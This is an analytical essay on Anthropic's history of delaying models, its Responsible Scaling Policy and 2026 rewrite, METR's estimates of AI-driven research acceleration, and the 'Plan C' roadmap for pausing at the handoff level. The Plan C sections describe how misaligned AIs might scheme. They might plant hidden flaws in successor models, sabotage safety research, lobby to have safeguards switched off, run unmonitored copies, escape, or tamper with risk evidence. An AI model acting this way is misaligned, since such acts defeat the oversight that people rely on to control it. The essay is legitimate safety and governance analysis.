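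Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone much. Studying their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The Claude of 2022 was weaker still. By this standard, delaying its release could have taught Anthropic little about aligning dangerous AI, so the case for the delay has to rest on postponing the race, which it did by about three months at most.

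### What early backers thought they had heard

Some people outside the company believed that the 2022 delay followed a general rule. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, reportedly concluded from talking to Amodei that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the AI frontier. This account comes from a commentator who read Moskovitz's statement before it disappeared from the internet.

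The writer Gwern Branwen says he discussed scaling with Amodei at some length in late October 2022, while Anthropic was still holding Claude back. He understood the policy to be that Anthropic would invest heavily and build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but release only second-best ones, waiting for somebody else to raise the public standard before catching up. He thought the first two generations of Claude fitted this policy. A critic of the company has since reported, second-hand, that a former FTX executive had the same impression.

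Anthropic held back Claude in 2022, but when it released Claude 3 in March 2024, the model was by some measures the most capable AI system available to the public, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini.

Several Anthropic employees, asked about Moskovitz's belief at a social gathering, said that not pushing the frontier "was never an explicit commitment", though it might have been something the company was generally trying to do a couple of years earlier. This account comes from the person who asked them and is not an official statement.

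Both sides accept that Anthropic may once have tried to stay behind the public frontier, but they disagree over whether anyone promised that it would continue. Gwern and Moskovitz drew similar conclusions from talking to Amodei, so he probably said something close to what they remember, but that doesn't show he meant it to bind the company. He may have described a current plan that his listeners took for a promise, changed his mind later, or let them believe something reassuring. If he did change his mind, he owed a clear explanation to at least the investors who had relied on the earlier policy.

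Some critics think the last possibility is the most likely, citing a fundraising pitch in which Anthropic reportedly told investors that the companies with the best models might soon be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Gwern answered that both messages could be true, because Anthropic could release the second-best model and still be so far ahead of everyone below it that new companies gave up. Others replied that investors putting in billions were unlikely to have accepted a promise never to sell the best product. Without a written version of the policy, nobody can settle the matter, and Anthropic could drop the practice without breaking any published rule.

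### Leading a race and speeding it up

The most serious criticism of Anthropic is that by building the best models it can, it makes everyone else go faster, including those it considers careless. Zarkesh (2026) makes this case in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and left about three months before writing. The criticism does not depend on whether anyone lied, and he believes that the founders were sincere and that Amodei cares deeply about the world.

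In his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to regard progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic sped up the race in three ways:

- It pushed the frontier forward itself.
- It helped Chinese developers, who can train their own models on the outputs of better ones, a technique called distillation.
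- It put pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that builds AI.

Zarkesh also describes how a sincere belief can produce this result. If Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead is altruistic, and each compromise that keeps it ahead becomes easier to justify. The argument works only while the rivals look worse, so the company has a reason to keep thinking badly of them. This makes it harder for Anthropic to trust them to keep an agreement to slow down. Zarkesh gives Anthropic much credit for its recent sacrifices, including the delayed training run, but finds its overall effect on the world hard to justify.

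An older version of the charge concerns work done before Anthropic existed. The essay *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate* looks at eight people who worked together at OpenAI, most of them on scaling up or releasing GPT-2 and GPT-3, and who later founded, led or advised Anthropic. It concludes that none of their safety progress was large enough to justify the speed-up they caused. Anthropic itself wrote in *Core views* that its founding team had led the effort to train GPT-3. Whether the safety progress justified the speed-up is much harder to check, because nobody knows when someone else would have trained a similar model.

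In the November essay, Amodei concedes that there "is a real tension here", because the leading company can pull others upward with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has managed the tension imperfectly and made many mistakes, but that its record validates the strategy and that it has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead.

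Amodei had set out the evidence in October 2026, when he answered Calvin with nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a cost to Anthropic. They include support for California's SB 53, strict safeguards against biological weapons, a refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz, a blogger who is often critical of Anthropic, agrees that the decisions were costly, though he thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei also admitted that the company could have handled some of the things Calvin criticised better.

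Most of the nine lost Anthropic sales, money or political goodwill. Only one, keeping its Mythos models from general release for four months, clearly lost it time against competitors. The list is good evidence that Anthropic will accept losses for safety, but it does not answer the charge of acceleration, because a company can turn away customers and still advance AI as fast as it can. Calvin's own list, which was largely about acceleration, included deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on automated AI research. Amodei regards these as ordinary business that predated his call for a slower pace.

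The events of 2022 offer evidence for both sides. Anthropic held back Claude and the race started anyway, so one company's restraint may matter less than Anthropic's critics suppose. But ChatGPT showed how much a single release can speed up an industry, and by 2024 Anthropic was making such releases itself.

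## Anthropic's written promise to delay while it is ahead

Anthropic held back the first Claude without any published rule on when to delay a model or for how long. It adopted one in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). At first it promised to stop whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. Since February 2026 it has promised to stop only under certain conditions, chiefly when it is clearly ahead of everybody else. This amounts to a heavily qualified written commitment to burn a lead.

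### The promise of 2023 to 2025

Under the first RSP, Anthropic sorted its protections into numbered AI Safety Levels and matched them to what its models could do. It committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. This commitment applied almost regardless of what competitors did. If Anthropic had trained a model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, it would have had to hold the model back until stronger protections were running, even if other companies were already selling something similar.

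The promise had exceptions. In the 2023 text, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI recklessly. In the 2024 and 2025 versions, a footnote let it lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the American government to regulate.

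Anthropic kept the main promise through three revisions but came to rely more on its own judgement in applying it. The company had found the first version hard to follow, and in version 2.0, from October 2024, it replaced tests fixed in advance with case-by-case arguments from its staff that a model was far enough from a capability threshold. It also raised the maximum time between full rounds of testing from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) lists small lapses from the first year, including one round of tests that finished three days late and tests in one field that did not establish the safety margin the policy called for. The company judged the added risk minimal in every case.

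Version 2.0 also added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which Anthropic split in two the following March. The lower threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher was a dramatic acceleration of progress. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the policy.

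### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic has amended the new policy several times since. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, was still the current text in November. In it, Anthropic cites a collective action problem, in which one party acting alone cannot secure the result everybody wants. The company argues that the danger from AI depends on several developers. If one pauses while others go ahead with weak protections, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence events. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

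Karnofsky described this inaction risk in 2022 for his imaginary company Magma, and Anthropic's rules now include it. Anthropic responded by separating two sets of measures that its old policy had treated as one. The first set is its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever anyone else does. The second is a much stricter set of recommendations that would keep the risk low if the whole industry adopted them, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

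Two kinds of publication now partly replace the old promise. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets safety goals that it describes as public but not as hard commitments. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their dangers.

### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic retained a narrower promise to delay in an appendix on its competitors. Most of it concerns "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI R&D.

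The first scenario, "Anthropic in the lead", applies when Anthropic has developed a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic must then have a strong argument, along the lines of its recommendations for the industry, that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Without one, it will delay both development and deployment until it has one, or until "we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

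That last condition makes the promise an instance of burning the lead. The meaning of "significant" sets the reserve in the formula for a shrinking lead. Suppose Anthropic were six months ahead. If it considered any lead over two months significant, a full stop could last four months. If it considered only a lead of more than five months significant, it could resume after one month.

In another scenario, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic then promises to match or exceed their overall level of protection and to delay until it does. The promise does not apply if even one of these competitors cannot make that argument. A player in Carlsmith's stag hunt should behave the same way, holding back as long as the others do.

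The remaining scenario, "general upleveling", covers single improvements. If a competitor adopts a protection significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could copy it with about the same effort or less, Anthropic promises to try hard to match it. It does not promise to delay while it tries.

None of these covers a careless rival close behind, which is the case Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. In that case, Anthropic can go ahead without a delay but must explain itself publicly. If it considers the risk from the whole industry high and goes ahead partly because rivals would impose that risk anyway, it must describe how it compares with those rivals, the benefits of its continued development, and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If that reasoning plays a major role, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who normally decide, also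 need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to hold it to its mission.

Anthropic can always do more than the appendix requires. In version 3.1 (April 2026), it stated explicitly that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, and it now writes that it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover.

### What the company would have to know

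Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence about other companies' plans, but it can end a delay once it no longer believes its lead is significant. Uncertainty therefore favours going ahead both before and during a delay. A company that cannot tell whether a rival is three months behind or nine lacks the clear evidence that would oblige it to stop.

Such doubts arise easily because a leader can only guess how long its lead is. Anthropic admits that in many cases it will lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. It has not specified how many months "soon" or "significant" means.

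It is more specific about the argument it would need in order to continue. At the automated R&D threshold, its recommendations call for a strong case on three points:

- Nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the company's products or stealing its models. Anthropic expects this to require roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a think tank.
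- Insiders with the highest access, up to and including the chief executive, cannot use the models to cause one either.
- The models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

The last point is the hardest to establish. Anthropic notes that by this stage AI systems might be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment, and might be good at deception. Whoever writes the argument would have to consider whether the models had tampered with the evidence. No developer can reliably rule that out, so a delay that lasted until the argument was sound could outlast any realistic lead.

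Anthropic's executives make the first judgement on all of this. The company must commission an outside review if it redacts the public version of a Risk Report on a highly capable model so heavily that readers can't assess its conclusions. Reviewers may publish their disagreements, but they can't order a delay.

### The dispute over the dropped promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that nothing in the new policy blocks an unsafe release. He writes that Anthropic has taken back its commitment not to release potentially unsafe models. He says it commits to safety only when it is in the lead, and that even that commitment holds "unless they change their minds again". He also complains that Anthropic will match competitors' protections only if doing so causes no delay. Under the current text, that is true of individual improvements, but Anthropic does promise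 to wait in the scenario where every competitor is careful.

Karnofsky, who worked on the policy at Anthropic, published his own defense of the change when it came out. He argued that a binding requirement is useful when it is demanding but achievable, as with Anthropic's protections against people who try to trick Claude into helping with biological weapons. When a company has no realistic way to meet the requirement in time, its staff come under pressure to interpret the rule loosely or find that a model has not quite reached the threshold. Anthropic makes a similar point in the policy, calling its new goals "ambitious, yet achievable" and crediting the old RSP with the same kind of useful pressure.

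The events of February 2026 give this defence some support. Anthropic had just reported that its verdict on Opus 4.6 was partly subjective, and the verdict was convenient for the company. But the new policy keeps the same incentive, since Anthropic still decides whether a model is highly capable and still takes on extra duties if it is.

According to GovAI, Anthropic's main argument is that if it slowed down while others did not, it would fall behind and let less responsible developers take the lead. That is a reason not to stop when rivals are close, but it is a weaker reason for withdrawing the promise in February, when by Anthropic's own account rivals had not yet put it in that position. The footnote in the old policy already covered a competitor that passed a threshold without protections, so Anthropic could have waited and used it.

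Waiting to change the rule would also have had drawbacks. A company that abandons a rule during a crisis looks worse than one that changes it beforehand and publishes its reasons, and employees would meanwhile have been planning around a promise their managers did not expect to keep. Anthropic had always called the RSP a living document, and it amended the policy openly. Replacing the old rule did not violate it. Still, the old promise was valuable mainly because it would hold when it became hard to keep, and Anthropic gave it up as that time approached. Anyone who joined the company or trusted it because of the promise has a fair complaint.

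The change may also spread through Amodei's race to the top. If competitors copy Anthropic's commitments, they can copy its exceptions as well.

### The automated R&D threshold

Appendix A matters most once Anthropic has a highly capable model, so the company's definition of that threshold is very important. Either of two conditions is enough to meet it.

One is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company takes to mean at most five times the cost of employing them.

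The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

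Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a calculation. Suppose that in a normal year a developer triples the computing power it uses to train its models and also triples the efficiency of its methods. Its effective computing power then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At twice that rate, it would make two years of progress in one, a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. If computing power still only triples, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which normally takes three years. So research on methods has to go about three times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast.

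Researchers' labour has to speed up more than their output does. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so research output grows with the square root of their product. If computing power stays the same, doubling output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra adds that good ideas get harder to find the faster researchers use them up, which raises her very uncertain estimate of the labour speed-up at Anthropic to about ten times.

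Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February. In version 3.0 it described AI that would compress two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is far easier, and Anthropic ruled out that reading in version 3.1. In version 3.4 it clarified that the threshold is not met if AI does a huge share of the research but progress stays at its old pace because everything else is getting harder, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway recursive self-improvement, and it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A company could therefore hand most of its research to AI without ever having a "highly capable" model under this condition.

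### METR's estimate

The main outside check on Anthropic's judgement comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed largely because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also warned that research could speed up substantially well before AI automated all of it.

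The next disagreement was over how close AI had come to doubling the speed of Anthropic's research. In its public August report, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also saw the private version, in which the central estimate was just below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

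In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Anthropic's public sentence was therefore defensible, but it gave readers much less information than "roughly two" would have.

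METR published the review on 5 November alongside a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining benchmark scores for unreleased models along with data on computing power and staffing. METR did not test the unreleased models itself. It accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

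Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Uncertainty about the individual scores gives a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

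METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji reactions, employees told METR that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. That is close to Cotra's estimate, but METR gave the polls little weight.

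Two things weaken the case for a doubling. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which makes the later rise look steeper, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR added models from other developers. METR suggested that the estimate fell either because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models' capabilities or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

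Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR for much of its case. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. Writing for herself, she concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz was less surprised than she was. He pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that about six weeks earlier Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

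### How Anthropic came to declare the threshold met

Anthropic changed its account of the threshold in successive versions of its prospectus that autumn, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the versions. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it admitted that this had already occurred once, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, judging by "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than by what it had observed in current models.

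A day earlier, in the documentation for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are consistent because the threshold covers expected progress as well as observed progress. Including expected progress makes sense because benchmark scores measure the results of research already done, so a company that waits for them to double will react late. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than scores. Anthropic redacted some of its forecasts from METR's report, and in the prospectus it gave no dates, named no models and did not say how much acceleration it expected.

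### Whether the promise to delay now applies

Anthropic has not announced that it is in the lead scenario. Its prospectus said only that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. METR examined how fast Anthropic was moving and how dangerous its models were, but not whether the company was obliged to delay. Commentators have also focused on the threshold, and none is known to have argued that the lead clause now applies.

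The clause may not apply, because it depends on a highly capable model that exists or will exist imminently, whereas Anthropic's announcement concerned its rate of progress and some unnamed future models. Anthropic could reasonably say that it has met the threshold but has no such model yet if the first of those models is six months away, but not if it is a few weeks away.

Even then, the company would need clear evidence that nobody else was close. A developer that doubles its speed while its rivals keep their old pace gains a month of lead every month, so METR's finding suggests Anthropic's lead may be growing. But METR compared Anthropic with its own past, and Anthropic's rivals may be accelerating too. The redactions suggest Anthropic believes it knows things its competitors don't, but that is far from clear evidence that none of them will soon have a comparable model.

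Anthropic's prospectus also suggests that the company is unlikely to pause voluntarily. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as saying that the company's core plan is to achieve recursive self-improvement, that it will lose to its rivals otherwise, and that it will not slow frontier AI development on its own. A company that says this to investors probably won't conclude that it has a comfortable lead.

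The question would have been simpler under the old policy, which required Anthropic to show that it had the safeguards needed for a dramatic acceleration or else stop, unless it invoked the exception for reckless competitors and said so. Under the new policy, the next Risk Report should provide the best evidence of how Anthropic interprets its promise. The last report was published in August and the next is due within six months, so it should appear by February 2027. Anthropic may pause for any reason, so the six-week delay covered by Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, which the company could extend in January, does not by itself mean that Anthropic considers itself bound to wait.

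## Plan C: when a responsible leader should stop

Anthropic has promised to delay a dangerous model while it is clearly ahead, but it has not settled at what capability level a pause would do the most good or how the pause should end. Greenblatt has worked on both problems. He set out a range of plans in October 2025, and in 2026 he and Larsen wrote a detailed roadmap for one of them, Plan C. The AI Futures Project published the roadmap as a supplement to *AI 2040*.

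### Five plans and the time each one allows

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt ranks the possible responses to misaligned AI by political will, meaning how much governments and companies are ready to give up to avoid a takeover by AIs. Less will means less time for safety work. Despite the title, he describes five plans:

- Plan A needs strong international cooperation and allows about ten years of slow, controlled development with heavy investment in safety.
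- Plan B relies on the American government, which secures a lead of one to three years for a concentrated safety effort.
- Plan C relies on a leading company, which spends its own lead of two to nine months on alignment and then hands over to AIs quickly and perhaps clumsily.
- Plan D is for a company that gives safety little support. A small internal team uses limited computing power to get safety research out of the AIs and to prepare a handoff with a plausible chance of being safe.
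- Plan E is for a world in which almost nobody is trying, so the main job is to create political will.

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, with the other plans in between. These are one person's judgements. He came second among 413 entries in a ranking of AI forecasters for 2025, but that ranking covered questions that resolve quickly, and nobody can score a takeover forecast in the same way. His estimates imply that most of the danger depends on how people respond, since moving from Plan E to Plan A removes 68 of the 75 percentage points.

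Plan A has the lowest risk, but Greenblatt thinks people who want to reduce the danger should work mainly on Plans C and D. The value of working on a plan depends on both how safe it would be and how likely anyone is to carry it out. Plans C and D also depend on the staff and leaders of a few companies, whereas Plan A requires governments to agree.

*AI 2040* has a similar list of plans, which Mowshowitz summarises in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Plan C is called "Burn the Lead" and roughly matches the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, with a bit more awareness of the danger. Plan B is now a fight with China in which America sabotages other projects to gain time. Plan E is gone, and a new Plan S would shut down the development of superintelligence altogether. *AI 2040* is sympathetic to Plan S but doesn't recommend it, on the grounds that such an agreement would be unstable and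 hard to win support for. Plan D is a straight race to superintelligence, and on Mowshowitz's summary the world was on that path before Anthropic's Mythos models appeared and mostly still is.

On that view, Plan C would already be an improvement, and a company could adopt it as soon as its leaders were willing to stop.

### The company the roadmap has in mind

Greenblatt and Larsen describe their roadmap as a very rough draft, similar to internal research notes. They wrote it for a company with a lead of one to twelve months whose leaders will make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, to avoid an AI takeover. But by default, these leaders lean towards going ahead, and they will accept a large risk of takeover to improve their chances of winning.

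The same advice would suit an American government that was worried enough to regulate its companies strictly but unwilling to fall behind China or sabotage Chinese projects. In that case, the lead to use up would be America's lead over China.

Plan C also assumes that the government leaves the company in charge. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* found it strange that the project had not considered a government takeover of the AI companies. The commenter thought the political motives for one would be strong and that the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry, already provided the legal authority. If that happened, a company's resolve to pause would matter much less.

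### Preparation, then the first dangerous models

The roadmap has four phases. The first, preparation, has already begun and lasts until the company has what Greenblatt and Larsen call initial transformative AI. Such AI either makes AI research labour more than three times as productive or can do virtually all of a fairly senior research engineer's job as it was in early 2025. Until then, they think, AIs are too weak to pose a major threat to humanity directly or to transform safety research.

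If Cotra's estimate of a roughly tenfold speed-up in research labour at Anthropic is even half right, the company has already left the preparation phase. Clymer would consider slowing down from this point on, but Greenblatt and Larsen would keep going.

The second phase, called mitigation and elicitation, runs from that point to the start of the pause. The company keeps building stronger models, using control to limit the harm they could do and trying to elicit as much good safety work from them as it can. Both efforts become urgent at the same time, because models that can speed up research a great deal can also do serious damage if they are scheming.

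Greenblatt and Larsen rank the dangers of this phase by asking what a misaligned AI would want. Earlier AIs will train and test the most powerful future ones, so an AI that wants lasting influence should try to shape its successors. The top-ranked danger is therefore an AI planting hidden flaws in the next model, followed by sabotage of safety research and an AI gaining enough political influence inside the company to have its safeguards switched off. Escape ranks lower because most of the computing power an AI would need is inside the company. Several of these plots become easier if an AI can run unmonitored copies of itself on the company's machines, so preventing that is a separate priority.

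The company also has to expect less help from AI with safety than with capabilities. Safety research relies more on judgement and is harder to check, which makes it harder to train AIs to do it well. One estimate in the roadmap raises the speed-up of AI research to the power of 0.6 to get the speed-up of safety research:

safety speed-up = (AI research speed-up)^0.6.

A threefold speed-up of AI research labour then makes safety work 3^0.6, or about 1.9, times as fast. At the level of a "superhuman coder", which the roadmap links to a 15-fold speed-up, safety work goes about 5.1 times as fast. The average speed-up of safety work over the period between those two levels is about threefold.

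Throughout the second and third phases, the company should also use some of its AI labour to gain more time. AIs could, for example, develop technology for verifying international agreements or produce demonstrations of the danger that make governments more willing to act. If this worked, the company could switch to Plan A or B and would have years instead of months.

### Why the default is to stop at the handoff level

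The third phase is the pause, when the company uses up its lead. By default it begins when AIs reach a level that Greenblatt and Larsen call Min-H, short for minimum handoff. An AI at this level has enough general ability to take over the management of AI development, if it is also aligned and the company makes some narrow improvements to its skills. It must at least be able to automate AI R&D and ongoing technical safety work.

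Min-H measures ability, so a scheming AI can reach it. During the pause, the company stops raising general capability and tries to make the AIs trustworthy and good at research whose results are hard to check, neither of which Min-H covers.

The roadmap only loosely explains why it chose this level, but its points can be combined into an argument. The argument starts from the claim that a month's pause yields more safety work when the AIs are stronger. Suppose a company can pause for five months. Under the 0.6 formula, pausing at the threefold speed-up would yield about 9.7 months' worth of ordinary safety research, while pausing at the 15-fold speed-up would yield about 25. Pausing later also lets researchers study AIs more like the ones they eventually need to trust.

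This argument favours waiting but doesn't show at what point waiting should end. To identify that point, Greenblatt and Larsen have to assume that control can keep the danger fairly low up to Min-H and that the danger rises sharply beyond it. They expect Max-C, the limit of control, to lie above Min-H, though they aren't certain. If they are wrong, the company could be using AIs it can no longer contain before it reaches its planned stopping point.

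Redwood Research, a safety research group, published *How do we more safely defer to AIs* in February 2026. In it Greenblatt, the group's chief scientist, gives reasons for not going much further. He would hand over to AIs whose thinking is no better than that of top human experts. People can check the work of such AIs more easily, and the AIs are less likely to be schemers. Any that are schemers will find it harder to seize power. Weaker models are also less useful to a thief or to an insider planning a coup, although Greenblatt thinks a company needs strong defences against both by then anyway.

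More capable AIs would work faster, but he thinks this matters little. AIs at the level of human experts might already run more than 30 times as fast as people, and most of the time would go to the months people need to make the handoff safe. Suppose people need four months to prepare, and the AIs must then do work that would take humans twenty months. AIs 20 times as fast as people would finish in one month, for a total of five. AIs 500 times as fast would finish in about a day, for a total of just over four months. The company would save less than a month by trusting a much more dangerous system.

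A similar bottleneck limits safety research before the handoff. The company doesn't yet trust its AIs, so people have to understand the AIs' results well enough to know that the research is sound. Results from a smarter model would have to wait for the same checks.

Greenblatt also worries that companies' biases will lead them to use safety as an excuse to keep scaling, arguing that the next model will be a better safety researcher, while they put off preparing a handoff because giving power to AIs sounds frightening. He would therefore set a strong default of staying near the minimum, even though a somewhat stronger AI might be better.

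### How hard Min-H is to recognise

A company can measure how much faster its research goes, but it can't tell from that figure whether it has reached Min-H. Larsen's 80% range for the speed-up of AI R&D at Min-H is 5 to 100 times, and Cotra's estimate for Anthropic would already fall inside it. AIs could speed up coding enormously while remaining poor at the conceptual research that a handoff requires, in which case Min-H would arrive only after everything else had sped up hugely.

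That possibility is a problem for the plan, which was to stop before AIs became extremely dangerous. Greenblatt acknowledges this and gives an example. A handoff may require AIs that learn from little data as efficiently as the best human experts, since some of the decisions involved have very little data behind them. But an AI that learned that well and could also read far more than any person might soon become far better than people at most things. There would then be no stage at which an AI was good enough to take over the work but still roughly human in ability. He tentatively thinks that AIs can manage without this kind of learning by using more data and their other advantages.

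One response is to train AIs on the skills a handoff needs, such as careful reasoning about confusing problems, so that they develop those skills earlier relative to more dangerous ones. But training an AI to reason better about open-ended problems is capabilities research, and it may speed up the progress the company is trying to keep pace with.

### When to stop earlier or keep going

Greenblatt and Larsen treat Min-H as the default stopping point but list reasons to stop earlier. A company with an unusually large lead could pause before Min-H and again when it got there. A company whose rivals depend mainly on stolen American work could also slow down early without giving up much. A third reason is that control might fail before Min-H.

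The authors' advice on the third and most serious case is uncomfortable. They think that under Plan C the total risk is probably lowest if the company accepts some danger of losing control at the earlier stage and saves its time for making the handoff safe. In Carlsmith's terms, they would let the company go beyond its safety range for a while, because a rival will otherwise catch up before the harder work is done. This advice depends on their estimates of the two risks, and a company eager to continue could easily misjudge both in its own favour.

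They go further for the case where time is very short and scheming seems fairly unlikely before Min-H. A company might then stop spending resources on control altogether and use them to prepare the handoff. They present this as a bet for a situation that already looks desperate.

Other conditions favour continuing past Min-H:

- Control still works well on smarter AIs, and those AIs really do speed up the research. People's ability to check it would then no longer be the bottleneck.
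- The company has a method that it is confident will prevent scheming at higher levels, but it hasn't finished preparing the handoff.
- The company is aiming for an ending other than a handoff, and that ending needs stronger AI.
- The company's leaders won't stop, as in Plan D, so the safety team has to do its work on whatever models they build.

Greenblatt and Larsen doubt the first two will apply, because they expect human understanding to limit the research and scheming to be the main obstacle to a handoff.

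The pause has no fixed end date. Signs that the AIs are scheming or that preparations are going slowly are reasons to extend it, while faster competitors are a reason to finish sooner. Greenblatt's test for the handoff is whether trusting the AIs looks better than the alternatives. He warns that it could look better while the risk is still extreme, simply because time is running out.

### The lead that has to remain

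A company that used up its whole lead on the pause would leave its AIs an almost impossible job. The fourth phase begins at the handoff, when the AIs start running the project and people inside the company no longer need an overall strategy. But rivals are still building AI, perhaps carelessly, so the company's AIs have to keep each new generation aligned while staying strong enough to deal with what those rivals build.

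Greenblatt hopes the first trusted AIs don't have to be perfect. If they are aligned, wise and competent enough, each generation will make the next one better in these ways. He calls this condition a Basin of Good Deference. He is pretty confident that something like it exists, but it is unclear how good the first AIs must be to start inside it. If they start outside it, their faults could grow with each generation.

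Keeping each generation in the basin costs effort that rivals may not spend. Greenblatt measures this as a tax, the effort spent on keeping AIs trustworthy as a proportion of the effort spent on making them more capable. A simple calculation shows how the tax uses up the lead. Suppose that reaching a level at which the AIs can secure the situation takes x months of capabilities work after the handoff, the tax is t, and the company has kept a lead of R months. The company gets there in x(1 + t) months. A rival that pays no tax and otherwise works at the same speed gets there in R + x. The company arrives first only if

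R > t × x.

With two months of capabilities work and a tax of 50%, the leading developer needs a lead of more than one month. Greenblatt mentions that the tax could be ten times the capabilities effort. In that case the developer needs a lead of more than twenty months, which no company on Plan C would have.

Greenblatt guesses that at this stage, AIs that start out well have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead, such as one month. They can negotiate for more time or share their safety methods, and he expects the tax to fall as intellectual work becomes abundant. But the estimate assumes that the AIs start out well, which is the hardest part, and his essay mostly sets aside scheming. He also admits that nobody will know in advance how much lead the AIs will need, so the company will have to guess how to divide its months between the pause and the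 time after it.

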